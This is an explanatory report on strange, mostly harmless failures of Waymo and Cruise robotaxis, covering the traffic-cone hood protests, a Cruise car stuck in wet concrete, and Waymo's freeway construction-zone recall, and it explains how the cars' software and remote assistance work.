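# Odd, low-harm failures of Waymo and Cruise robotaxis and what they show about machine error

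## How a robotaxi drives, what it does when unsure, and what an error mode is

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself without a human driver on board. Waymo and Cruise put the first large fleets of them on American streets, and between 2022 and 2026 their cars failed in ways that looked strange but mostly hurt nobody. Some stopped because people had put traffic cones on their hoods, one drove into wet concrete, and others froze at fire scenes or honked at each other at night. To judge whether such failures differ in kind from those of human drivers, we first need to know who ran the cars and how the cars drive.

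### Waymo and Cruise

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, began test drives in San Francisco in 2009 with people behind the wheel. General Motors (GM) bought Cruise, then a start-up, in 2016 and put more than $10 billion into it (Wessling, 2024, *GM will no longer fund Cruise's robotaxi development*). In early 2022, both companies began carrying passengers in San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. Cruise carried members of the public, while Waymo started with its own employees.

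In California, such a service needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses companies that carry passengers. According to a CPUC press release (2023), by the summer of 2023 both companies could give free driverless rides anywhere in San Francisco at any hour. Cruise could also charge for driverless rides in parts of the city between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., while Waymo could charge only if a safety driver sat in the car. On 10 August 2023 the commission voted 3–1 to let both companies charge for driverless rides around the clock. The cars were already on the streets, but the vote gave the companies a reason to run more of them. The city government objected and asked for a stay of the decision, arguing that San Francisco would "suffer serious harm" (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Waymo and Cruise Receive CPUC Authorizations to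 Collect Fares*, 2023). Even John Reynolds, a commissioner who spoke in favor of the technology, acknowledged that the data to compare the cars with human drivers did not yet exist.

The fleets were small then. At a hearing that week, Waymo said it had 250 cars in San Francisco, and Cruise said it ran 300 at night and 100 by day, according to Axios' *Robotaxis can now charge for 24/7 rides in San Francisco* (2023).

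Cruise did not last long after that. California suspended its permits after a collision with a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, as KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis* recounts in its report on the company's end. On 10 December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding the robotaxi work and move Cruise's engineers into its own driver-assistance program. ABC News' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* quotes GM as citing the time and money that growth would take and a more competitive market. A Cruise fault that had not recurred by the end of 2023 therefore had few further chances to do so.

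Waymo kept growing, and in February 2026 it reported a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is the last firm figure from the company, and later ones come from the press. Herger (2026), in *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*, cites a city-by-city count by Bloomberg with more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles, and at least 3,600 across the ten largest cities in the count. Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, puts the total in October 2026 at roughly 4,000, citing unnamed people who spoke to the news site Semafor. The two numbers are roughly consistent.

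### A van in the lane

Suppose a delivery van has stopped in the right-hand lane of a San Francisco street with its hazard lights on while its driver delivers a parcel. A person driving up behind it waits for a gap and goes round with hardly a thought.

The driving software needs several steps to do the same. (Waymo calls its software the "Waymo Driver", which newcomers may take to mean a person.) Waymo's *How we’ve built the World’s Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) lists the steps in order: the system has to know where it is and where it is going, detect what is around it, predict how other road users will move, plan, and carry out the plan.

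A robotaxi senses its surroundings with lidar, cameras and radar. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to build a 3D picture on all sides of the car, out to 300 meters according to Waymo's *A suite of sensors means safer rides, safer roads*. Cameras pick up detail and color, such as the van's blinking lights, and radar measures speed well. The software combines these readings to detect a van-sized object at a certain distance with a speed of zero.

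The car also carries a detailed map that Waymo made in advance. The software compares live sensor data with the map and identifies the van as temporary because it is not on the map. The comparison can also reveal that the road itself has changed, for example because a crew has closed a lane, and the car can then take another route. Waymo (2020) described this check and reported that its mapping drives had found hundreds of mannequins outside shops in the Fashion District of Los Angeles, which software could mistake for pedestrians about to cross.

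Then the software has to work out what the van is doing there. A stationary van may be parked, or it may be the last vehicle in a queue at a red light, and the car should respond differently in each case. Cruise explained in a blog post how its cars told the two apart. According to Digital Trends' summary, the cues were whether the hazard lights were on, how long the vehicle had stood still, and whether it was a type that often double-parks, such as a delivery truck. People use these clues without thinking, but engineers had to train the software to use them.

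Waymo says its software then predicts many possible paths for every road user nearby, and treats a cyclist differently from a car. The van might pull away or its door might swing open, the courier might step out from behind it, or an oncoming car might reach the gap first. Based on these predictions, the software chooses a speed, lane and steering, which here may mean waiting or crossing the center line to pass. It repeats all these steps as the car moves, so it immediately drops a plan to pass if the van's door opens.

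The design of these parts has changed. Waymo's *Demonstrably safe AI for autonomous driving* (December 2025) describes a fast component that merges camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects, and a slower vision-language model (a model trained on pictures and text together) for scenes that are harder to interpret. Cars that went wrong in 2022 or 2023 ran earlier software, so this design should not be used to explain their behavior.

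Now suppose the robotaxi pulls up behind the van and stays there for ten minutes while a bystander films it. The software may have mistaken the van for queued traffic. It may have classed the van correctly but kept predicting that the courier was about to step out. Or it may have got both steps right, but the planner had a rule against crossing that particular line. The video looks the same in all three cases, which is the main reason the causes of robotaxi failures are so hard to establish from outside.

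### When the software is unsure

"Unsure" is shorthand for a state of the car's software, which Waymo defines only loosely. In a letter of 17 February 2026, published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Waymo wrote that its software contacts staff in an "ambiguous situation" where more context may help, even if the car could confidently proceed. A call for help therefore does not show that the car was stuck.

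The mildest response to ambiguity is to slow down and keep collecting data, since many unclear situations resolve themselves, as when a courier gets back into a van. The car can also stop. Whether moving or stopped, it can send a question to remote assistance, Waymo staff who answer from distant offices. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site with an odd arrangement of cones, where the software sends a question about which lane the cones are meant to close and a person answers. That person sees live video from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D rendering of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene came about. In harder cases, the person can tell the car to use a particular lane or draw a path for it to consider.

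Waymo says in its letter that the staff "do not directly control, steer, or drive the vehicle". They also do not watch particular cars. A free staff member with the right certification answers each question, in seconds on average, and then returns to the pool. The software keeps driving in the meantime and may reject the advice. In one case that Waymo cites, the car delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter that path. Waymo says the software resolves the vast majority of its questions before anyone replies.

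One partial exception is a Waymo tool that would let a specially trained employee prompt a stopped car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to get it off a high-speed road and onto the shoulder. As of February 2026, staff had used it only in training. Tesla's letter to the senator shows that the distinction between advising and driving is real, because its remote staff may take direct control as a last resort, at no more than 10 mph. Koopman's *Remote Assistants for Autonomous Vehicles* cites an industry document that also lists remote driving and remote monitoring as separate activities.

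Waymo's description of its own back office has had some outside checking. Waymo (2025) reported an audit of the program, and the letter names the auditor as the certification firm TÜV SÜD, which spent several days at one of the offices examining whether the work there counted as assistance or driving. The audit supports the claim that nobody steers the cars remotely, though the public has the result only through Waymo. There is no public information on how often the cars need help. Waymo withheld the number as a trade secret, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Markey's office, reports that all seven companies the senator had written to refused to give theirs.

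A remote worker who can't steer a robotaxi can still lead it into an error by giving it bad advice. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, reached a school bus that was loading children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reports that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop. It sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An employee in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Senator Markey's staff took the case as evidence against the companies' assurance that the software ignores dangerous advice. They seem right on that point, at least when the advice is a plain answer to a question of fact. They also wondered whether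 a slow connection or a missing U.S. license had played a part. Waymo's overseas agents work in the Philippines and this answer came from Michigan, so a long-distance link to an overseas office cannot have been the cause.

If neither the software nor the staff can find a safe way to continue, the car is supposed to put itself into a minimal risk condition, which is usually a stop. Waymo's cars have Level 4 automation, which, according to the NTSB, means the system must manage its own failures and stop safely without a driver to take over. The car typically pulls over, and Waymo says its cars can do this even after losing contact with the staff. The car may then set off again by itself, or Waymo sends a crew to fetch it.

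"Minimal" is relative to what the software can detect and weigh. Stopping at the curb of a quiet street is about as safe as a car gets, but stopping in the middle of a lane with an ambulance behind shifts the risk to other people. Sometimes someone at the scene has to move the car. During a shooting in 2026, a police officer climbed into a Waymo and, with Waymo's staff on the line, took nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a parking garage, according to Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 staff on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, which is enough only if the cars don't all need help at once.

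### Human errors and alien ones

The standard classification of human error comes from the British psychologist James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, which sorts unsafe acts by what went wrong between intention and action. In a slip, the plan is fine but the person's attention fails while carrying it out, as when a driver means to brake and hits the accelerator. A lapse is a failure of memory, such as forgetting the headlights when pulling out of a brightly lit garage at night. In a mistake, the person does what she meant to do, but the plan was bad, as when a driver turns left because she wrongly judges that the gap in oncoming traffic is long enough. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, such as doing 45 in a 30 zone because the road is empty. Reason kept violations separate because they have more to do with motives than with thinking, and he did not assume that people who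 commit them want to do harm.

Reason's catalogue does not fit software neatly. A robotaxi does not get distracted or speed because it is running late. Most of its failures would count as "mistakes", since the car did what its planner computed, but that category would then cover everything from a misread cone to a wrong turn. The word "violation" is also confusing, because regulators use it to mean that a robotaxi broke traffic law, with no claim about intent. More fundamentally, Reason's types depend on what was going on in the driver's head, and the nearest equivalent for a robotaxi is in company logs.

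It works better to describe errors from outside. An error mode is a recurring way of going wrong, described by what sets it off and what the system then does. "Stops and stays put when there is an object on the hood" is an error mode; a single unexplained stop is not one yet. Some error modes are alien, meaning that they fall outside the familiar kinds of human mistake and that things which would not trouble a competent driver set them off. Three questions help to tell:

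1. Would the situation trouble a competent driver?
2. Did the car register trouble and respond sensibly?
3. Would every car in the fleet do the same?

Heavy fog troubles human drivers too, so a car that crawls through it is not making an alien error. A traffic cone on the hood, by contrast, would delay a person only as long as it takes to get out and remove it. The comparison is with a competent driver because a standard that included drunk and distracted drivers would excuse nearly any failure.

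People on the street can often see whether a robotaxi has detected a problem, because it slows, stops, pulls over or calls for help. A car that drives into a hazard at full speed has failed to detect it, while a car that detects a problem and then blocks a junction has responded badly. These faults need different remedies. Blocking a junction makes better video, but driving on has more potential to injure people.

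When one person misjudges a gap, you learn little about other drivers, but an operator's robotaxis run the same or nearly the same software, so a fault in one is probably in all of them. Waymo's December 2025 recall over school buses covered 3,067 vehicles. A recall is a safety defect filing with NHTSA, the federal regulator of vehicle safety, and for a robotaxi the remedy is usually a software update. One good fix therefore also reaches every car. Even with shared software, an error may not recur, because no two street scenes are identical and, in the Austin case, a different employee might have given the right answer.

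An error mode is most clearly alien when the situation was easy for a person, the car responded badly or not at all, and the whole fleet shares the fault. Real cases are more mixed, and the Austin school bus episode was neither wholly alien nor wholly ordinary. The situation was easy, since a competent driver recognizes a school bus with flashing lights, yet five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo did. The car detected a problem and responded sensibly by stopping and asking for help, but the person in Michigan who replied made the error. The problem seems to extend beyond that one reply, because the Austin school district had reported a series of such incidents since the school year began, including others with Waymos.

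### How well a cause is known

Answers to those questions are only as good as the account of the cause behind them, and such accounts come in four grades.

The best evidence of a failure's cause is an explanation filed with a regulator. American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to report and describe it to NHTSA, and a false report has legal consequences. However, the company still writes the description itself, and it may be brief. Findings by federal investigators such as the NTSB also belong in this grade, with the advantage that the investigators do not work for the company.

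A cause the company gives in a blog post or a reply to a reporter ranks lower as evidence. It may well be true, and the company is usually the only party with the logs, but it chooses what to release and outsiders can't check the rest.

Below that are causes that outside engineers, journalists and city officials infer from video and the car's behavior. The car stuck behind the van shows the weakness of this method, since any of three faults could have made it stop. Inference is more reliable when there are many incidents to compare.

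The last grade, undisclosed, covers many of the odd cases. In these, the company retrieves its car without explaining the failure.

The grade reflects how well an event's cause is established, not how well the event itself is documented. In October 2025 NHTSA opened a file, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, after a media report about a single car in Atlanta. The file lists one report, no crashes and no injuries. It puts the event on an official record, but NHTSA learned of the event from the news, and a news report of what a car did is not evidence of why it did it. Grades can also change as investigations continue. The NTSB has published the sequence of events in Austin, including the wording of the question and the answer, but has not yet determined the probable cause.

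## The traffic cone on the hood, San Francisco, 2023

In July 2023 an anonymous group of activists in San Francisco published instructions for stopping a robotaxi with a traffic cone. The group said the trick worked on both Waymo's and Cruise's cars. It needed no skill and did no damage. Both companies objected, but neither answered when NPR asked why the cars stopped.

### The Week of Cone

The group, Safe Street Rebel, campaigns for public transport and against all cars, and it discovered the trick by chance. *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023) quotes an interview in which a member says that a few of them were out walking one night when they saw a robotaxi that seemed disabled, with a cone on its hood. They could not tell whether the cone had stopped the car or had been put there to mark a breakdown, so they tried it themselves and found that a cone was enough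 to stop a car.

On 5 July the group posted a TikTok video urging others to join its campaign, which it called the "Week of Cone". The CPUC planned to vote on 13 July on letting both companies expand. *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis* (Taylor, 2023) reports that the instructions were to find a cone, make sure the car was empty and place the cone gently on the hood. The video soon disappeared from TikTok, but a copy on Twitter drew more than three million views in two days, according to SFist's *Pranksters Claim They Can Stop Self Driving Cars With Orange Cones* (2023). The commission approved the expansion in August despite the campaign.

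The group complained that robotaxis blocked buses, emergency vehicles and ordinary traffic, and San Francisco's fire chief was making a similar complaint that summer. It also objected that nobody had consulted the city's residents. In Kerr's (2023) radio report for NPR, *Anonymous protesters immobilize driverless cars using traffic cones*, one organizer called them "unwilling beta testers". According to The Drive's *Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*, the group also cited pollution from batteries and tires, and would object to the cars whether or not a person was driving.

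The group had an interest in making the cars look foolish, so other people's accounts matter. The TikTok video was weak evidence, and SFist was skeptical of it at first, because its clips lasted only two or three seconds, too short to show that a car stays put. Kerr's report is much stronger evidence. She went out with the activists one night in August and watched them run up to an empty Waymo that was turning a corner at a busy intersection. They put a cone on the hood, and the car's side lights began to flash as it sat in the middle of the street. The Star's *Yes, many self-driving car opponents are Luddites* (2023), an opinion piece from July, also mentions hazard lights.

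The written version of Kerr's story, KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones*, says that if all goes to plan, the car stays frozen until someone removes the cone. She does not report how long the Waymo she watched stayed there or what it did afterwards.

KQED reported "dozens" of conings over a few months, which is few for fleets of several hundred cars. On most nights the protest could have stopped only a handful of cars, if any. The activists avoided bus routes and left cars with passengers alone. Kerr saw them run up to a car in an intersection and back off when they noticed people inside.

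### What the companies said

In a statement to The Drive, Waymo spokesperson Katherine Barna said, "Not only is this understanding of how AVs [autonomous vehicles] operate incorrect ..." and added that the company would report unsafe interference to the police. She did not say which part of the group's understanding was incorrect. She may have meant that a cone does not stop the car, but Kerr watched a Waymo stop some weeks later. She may also have meant that the car stops for some reason other than blocked sensors, or that the group was wrong to call it "disabled" when it could drive off once the cone was gone.

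Cruise did not dispute that a cone on the hood could disable its cars. Its spokesperson Hannah Lindow said in the San Francisco Examiner's *Cruise, Waymo pan TikTok of people disabling cars with cones* (2023) that the cones had not "impacted our fleet in a meaningful way overall". She listed Cruise's free rides for night workers and its food deliveries, and added that obstructing the cars "risks creating traffic congestion for local residents". SFist asked whether this amounted to admitting that the trick worked. Her statement comes close to an admission, since a car that could drive with a cone on its hood would not hold up traffic.

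The city's transport agency had its own worries about robotaxis, but its spokesperson told the Examiner that it "does not endorse ANY actions that may increase the number of disabled AVs". That is a fair point against the activists, whose protest added to the blocked streets they were complaining about.

### Why the car stops

Three explanations are in circulation or suggest themselves, and all three are outsiders' inferences. On the companies' side the cause is undisclosed.

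The activists guessed that the cone partly blocks the lidar on the roof. Hackaday's *Coning Cars for Fun and Non Profit* (2023) gives much the same account but says the cone blocks the cameras too. Stopping would make sense if the car had lost part of its forward view, but a cone hides only a strip of the road from any one sensor, and a Waymo has several kinds of sensor in different positions. Waymo wrote in 2021 that these sensors correct one another. For example, if a camera detects a stop sign, lidar can show that the sign is only a reflection in a shop window. With that much overlap, one cone should not leave the car blind. The software may still stop the car whenever something covers part of a sensor's view, however much the other sensors can see.

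Perhaps, instead, the car can see well enough, and the software treats the cone as an obstacle. As with the delivery van, the software looks for a path that stays clear of every object it detects. A cone on the hood touches the car and moves with it, so if the software applies its usual safety margin, no path will ever be clear. The software might also classify the object as a person, which would make the car even less likely to move.

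Tests of other driving systems provide some evidence that driving software can get stuck like this. Researchers at the University of California, Irvine, built a tool called PlanFuzz that searches for situations in which the planning part of the software misbehaves, and ran it on two open-source systems, Apollo and Autoware. Bell, writing for the university, reports that cardboard boxes and bicycles at the side of the road made the simulated or test vehicles stop permanently on empty streets and at intersections, although nothing was in their way. Ziwen Wan, one of the researchers, told NPR that such software can be as conservative as possible because a safety violation would be so serious. He had not tested Waymo's or Cruise's software, so his work makes the obstacle explanation more plausible for their cars but doesn't confirm it.

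Engineers may also have written a rule that the car must not move while anything is resting on it. Hackaday calls the stop failing safe, which fits this explanation. The flashing lights fit too, since a car merely waiting for a gap has no reason to turn them on. But a car that had stopped because a sensor was covered, or because it had no clear path, might well flash its lights too.

These explanations can overlap, since a partly covered sensor may be what triggers a rule about stopping. *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones*, in The Truth About Cars, reports a claim in the videos that any fairly large object on the hood would work, but a large object both blocks the view and sits in the way. A folded jacket would be a better test, because it lies too low to hide much of the road. If the car drove off with the jacket on its hood, blocked sensors would be the better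 explanation for the cone. If it stayed put, the software must be reacting to the object itself, and only the company's engineers could say whether it was following a special rule or had failed to find a path.

The coverage by NPR, the Examiner, SFist and Fortune cites no engineer or company document that settles the question. Even a patent on handling objects on the hood would show only that a company had considered a design, not what its cars were running in July 2023.

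### Was stopping a mistake?

People sometimes climb onto robotaxis too. Shortly before 2 a.m. around the start of September 2025, a crowd in San Francisco's Marina District surrounded an empty Waymo, and several men climbed on top of it. Wang (2025) reports in *Waymos stalled, confused in San Francisco as people climb* that three Waymos were stalled at one point, until police moved the crowd aside. In July 2026 a man in East Hollywood lay on a Waymo's shattered windshield, then got onto the roof and pulled out parts while traffic on Sunset Boulevard stopped, according to International Business Times' *Shirtless Man Arrested After Vandalizing Waymo*. Hardly anyone would want those cars to have driven on, since even a slow car can crush someone who falls off it, as Selika Josiah Talbott, a former federal adviser, pointed out to Wang.

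The same caution works badly with a cone. Let *p* be the chance that moving off will injure someone, *H* the harm if it does, and *D* the harm from waiting. Moving is worthwhile only if *p* × *H* is smaller than *D*. With a man on the hood, *p* is high and waiting is clearly better. With a cone, *p* is close to zero, but the software must establish that with high confidence before it can act on it. *D* seems negligible if only the empty car is counted, but waiting also blocks a lane and delays the people in the cars and buses behind. Whether Waymo's or Cruise's software gives that delay any weight, and how much, is not public.

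A human driver can avoid this calculation by getting out and removing the cone, but a robotaxi can't. Remote staff can only advise the car, and it isn't obvious that they should advise it to drive, because a loose cone can slide into the road or under a wheel. A passenger could remove the cone, but the activists coned only empty cars to avoid bothering passengers.

There is a good case that the car was right to stop. Someone has just run up to the front bumper to place the cone and may still be standing there. The car has detected that something is wrong and signals this to others. Most drivers would also stop if someone put a cone on their hood. Driving off by mistake could kill someone, while an unnecessary stop delays a few people by some minutes.

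This justifies stopping better than it justifies staying stopped. After half a minute the stranger has gone and only the cone remains, but the car is still blocking a live lane. The car was right to stop, and its failure is that it cannot start again on its own. An operator might fix that with better software or a crew that arrives quickly, but the easiest remedy is a person close enough to lift the cone off, and a robotaxi has no driver to do it.

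Removing the cone may not always be enough, either. In May 2021, in Chandler, Arizona, a Waymo with a passenger stopped among construction cones on the road. KESQ's *Traffic cones confused a Waymo self-driving car. Then things got worse* (2021) reports that a construction crew removed a cone from the car's path, but it still did not move. Some minutes later it pulled away by itself, while a Waymo worker was telling the passenger over the car's audio system that help was coming. Waymo blamed incorrect guidance from its own staff. Nothing was on the hood, so this was a different kind of error, but it suggests that robotaxis can go wrong when restarting as well as when stopping.

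### A harmless trigger as a means of attack

People can exploit any fault that they can trigger at will. The cone trick was cheap, worked on demand, and could be explained in a short video, and someone who learned it on one car could use it on the rest of the fleet. SFist called it an "easily exploitable Achilles heel" and warned of more serious threats than late-night pranksters. A robber could use it to trap a passenger, for instance, or someone could deliberately block a street that an ambulance needed. SFist also suggested that the pranksters were doing the companies' testing for them, which seems right, since they found and publicized a weakness while the stakes were low.

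The artist James Bridle anticipated this in his 2017 work "Autonomous Trap 001", which shows a car in a parking lot near Mount Parnassus in Greece, inside two rings of salt. Vice's *Meet the Artist Using Ritual Magic to Trap Self-Driving Cars* explains that the outer ring is dashed and the inner ring solid, which in road markings means that a car may drive in but not out. A car that always obeys road markings would be stuck. Science Gallery London's *Autonomous Trap 001* says that Bridle wrote the software and rigged up the cameras for his own self-driving car. The trap is a work of art, not a test of a commercial robotaxi. But it works on the same idea as the cone, that you can immobilize a machine if you know a rule that it will follow and that a person would break without a second thought, in this case by driving over the salt.

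Such a gap is harder to close than to find. If Waymo let its cars drive off with objects on the hood, people could no longer stop them with cones, but a car that misidentified a person as an object would drive off with the person on it. Until the software can distinguish the two with near certainty, avoiding injuries means leaving the cars somewhat open to pranks.

The law offers the companies limited help. SFist repeated TechCrunch's doubt that putting a cone on a car counts as vandalism, since vandalism means damaging property. Prosecutors in Denver took a similar view of a worse case in autumn 2026. A man in a Toyota Corolla had stopped in front of Waymos, set out cones and thrown eggs about 30 times since the service opened there in September. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* quotes the district attorney's office as saying that without damage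 it did not believe there had been a crime, though officials were still looking into it. Waymo disagreed, citing up to $2,000 in cleaning costs and the loss of the cars while they were out of service. Attack of the Fanboy's *A man in Denver has trapped and egged Waymo cars 30 times* reports that at least once there was a passenger inside. The passenger said he had felt safe and didn't think the man had noticed him.

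Neighbors of two Waymo charging lots in Santa Monica have at times blocked the way in and out. Waymo argued in court that these residents were the real nuisance, but the judge rejected the argument in July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo's noisy Santa Monica charging stations ordered to close overnight* (2026).

It is unclear whether a cone on the hood would still stop a Waymo. The Marina District case shows that Waymos still stopped for people on top of them in 2025, as they should. The Denver case doesn't settle the question about cones. Jalopnik's *A Ponytailed Man In Denver Threw Eggs At Waymos* says that cones effectively immobilized the cars, but the man put them on the road, in front of the cars or around them, and had also parked his Corolla in the way. Many human drivers would also have been stuck behind that Corolla, at least until they got out to move the cones.

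## The Cruise car in wet concrete, and Waymo cars in closed lanes

In the summer of the traffic cone protests, a Cruise car got stuck in fresh concrete on a San Francisco street that a crew was paving. In 2026, Waymo cars made a related error at much higher speed by entering freeway lanes closed for construction. Cruise does not seem to have published a technical cause for its case. Waymo had to describe its error to NHTSA, and its filings suggest that a robotaxi can end up on a closed road in more ways than the photographs of the stuck Cruise car would indicate.

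### Golden Gate Avenue, 15 August 2023

Five days after the CPUC let both companies charge for rides around the clock, an empty Cruise car entered a construction site on Golden Gate Avenue, in the Western Addition neighborhood, and sank its front wheels in wet concrete. Paul Harvey, who lives in the city, gave his explanation to SFGATE, the local news site that broke the story: "It thinks it's a road and it ain't." Gizmodo's *Self-Driving Car in San Francisco Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete* reports that Cruise workers later freed the car and that the company confirmed the retrieval by email. The article gives no explanation from Cruise for why the car drove in.

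Whether the car should have avoided the concrete depends on how clearly the crew had closed the street. In the New York Times article *Driverless Car Gets Stuck in Wet Concrete in San Francisco* (2023), a spokeswoman for the city's public works department said that cones marked off the work and that workers with flags stood at each end of the block. The city was fighting the robotaxis' expansion at the time and had no reason to play down its own precautions. If she was right, though, a competent driver would have had no trouble with the site.

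The cause is undisclosed, and Cruise lost its permits only ten weeks later, before anyone could tell whether the error would come back.

### Two chances to stay out

The car could have avoided the concrete if its software had recognized that the block was closed, whatever the state of the surface, or that the surface could not carry a car, even with no cones in sight. The software either recognized neither or did not stop the car in time.

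To recognize a closure, the software has to work out that several separate objects form a line, that the line means "keep out", and which piece of road lies behind it. It also has to distinguish a worker with a flag from a pedestrian standing at a corner. A car can detect every cone and still drive between two of them, because the gap is wide enough and the map shows a road on the other side. Bad advice from people can also cause errors. Waymo blamed guidance from its own staff when one of its cars got into trouble among cones in Chandler in 2021.

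The surface is even harder to recognize. A paving crew levels fresh concrete to the height of the finished road, so the lidar measures a flat surface where the map shows the road. Lidar also records how much of each pulse comes back. Water absorbs some of the infrared light, and a smooth wet surface reflects much of the rest away from the car, so wet concrete may return a weaker signal than dry concrete. But asphalt also returns a weaker signal after rain, and a robotaxi that refused to drive on wet asphalt couldn't operate for much of a San Francisco winter.

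Cameras can detect more clues. Fresh concrete has a sheen, no tire marks, and sometimes boards along its edge. Software can learn to recognize these signs if its training images include enough examples, but wet concrete is rare on the road, while puddles and dark patches of repaired asphalt, which can look similar, are common. Radar helps little because a flat road reflects most of the signal away from the car.

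None of these sensors measures how much weight a surface will bear. The car gets direct evidence of that only when its wheels slip and its nose drops, and by then it is stuck. Human drivers can't measure it either, but they can infer that concrete is wet from the mixer truck, the trowels and the man waving his arms. Most of the evidence is therefore in the surroundings, so software that fails to make sense of a construction site can miss both the closure and the wet concrete.

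A car can correctly suspect that a surface is unsafe and still respond badly. The nearest official parallel is a recall over flooded roads. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), filed on 6 May 2026, Waymo reported that on faster roads its cars "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. The software had detected the water, so the failure was in how the car responded. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten the weather limits on its service and update its maps, and every affected car had received it by 20 April. In May the company nonetheless paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. An operator can check a forecast for rain, but for paving work it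 would have to rely on a city's schedule, if one is published.

### Cruise and holes in the road

*Cruise Knew Its Self-Driving Cars Had Problems Recognizing Children*, a November 2023 article by Sam Biddle in The Intercept, drew on internal Cruise documents and chat logs. It reported that Cruise had known for more than a year that its cars had trouble detecting large holes in the road, including construction pits with people working in them. Cruise had estimated that, at its fleet size then, one of its cars would drive into an empty pit about once a year and into an occupied one about once every four years. Biddle also described video from a Cruise car that drove up to a pit surrounded by orange cones and stopped within inches of the workers, one of whom was waving a sign at it.

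A hole is hard to detect from a distance because its near edge hides much of the inside. If a sensor sits at height *h* above the road and the near edge of a hole of width *w* is at distance *d*, the sensor can see the far wall only down to a depth of *h* × *w* / *d*. With a sensor 2 meters up and a pit 1 meter wide, the car can see only the top 10 centimeters of the far wall from 20 meters away, however deep the pit is. At 25 mph, it covers that distance in under two seconds. From 5 meters away it can see 40 centimeters, but it has hardly any room left to brake.

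Cruise's spokesperson, Erik Moser, replied that the company's driverless cars had always performed better than a human benchmark and that it had made construction zone hazards a focus of its work. He cited better detection of cones, a policy of avoiding zones with digging, and help from remote staff. All of these depend more on recognizing the site around the hole than on recognizing the hole itself. That is sensible, since cones stand up from the road, unlike pits, but it gives the car little protection when it fails to recognize the site.

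The documents make the episode on Golden Gate Avenue look less like a freak event, because Cruise had expected its cars to drive into roadworks now and then. They do not explain what happened there, since wet concrete is level, so the geometry of holes does not apply to it, and the estimate of one pit a year was a forecast.

### Thirteen entries in five weeks

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix. Its co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, called freeway driving "very easy to learn but very hard to master" (Baron, *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*). Pierre Kreitmann, an engineering director, said that collisions are more severe at higher speeds and that construction can be different on freeways.

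Five months later, on 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs for a closed ramp and into a freeway construction zone. On 19 April five more Waymos in Phoenix did the same. Waymo reported these dates to the regulator in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The construction was pre-planned, so Waymo could in principle have known about it in advance. A company safety committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes, including better awareness of closures.

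Then on 18 May seven Waymos in the Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction and drove between the cones that marked the closure. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and dealt with the root causes.

Passenger Elliot Slade has described such a ride. He and his fiancée were going home from San Mateo to San Francisco in May when, he said, their Waymo reached a merge where lanes were disappearing, sped up past construction signs and lights, and was chased by police. In CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*, he recalls telling his fiancée, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo." The car eventually left the freeway for a residential neighborhood, and Waymo gave him three free rides worth up to $40 each. It isn't clear whether his was one of the seven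 cars of 18 May, but his account, including the car's speed, fits the defect Waymo later reported.

Twelve of the 13 entries happened on two days. When one human driver misses a closure sign, the next usually sees it, but seven cars running the same software are likely to misjudge similar cones in the same way. Waymo accepted this when it estimated that 100% of the recalled cars had the defect.

### What Waymo told the regulator in June

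Waymo notified NHTSA of the recall on 12 June. It covered all 3,871 cars that ran Waymo's fifth-generation system and could drive on freeways without a driver. According to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026), the remedy was then still in development, and Waymo was restricting freeway driving in the meantime.

On the form, Waymo left the cause of the defect blank. The nearest thing to a cause on record is in the description of the defect, where Waymo wrote that a car may enter a freeway construction zone and drive through it at speed because of "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", or because it fails to recognize the zone, or both.

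A car that fails to recognize the zone mistakes the closed lane for an open one. A car with the wrong priorities may have detected the cones but treats the closed lane as less bad than another hazard, such as a vehicle merging into its path. In a simple model, either fault can lead to the same result. Let *q* be the probability the software assigns to the lane being closed, *Z* the penalty engineers have set for driving in a closed lane, and *R* the penalty for staying close to the other hazard. The car moves into the lane whenever *q* × *Z* is smaller than *R*.

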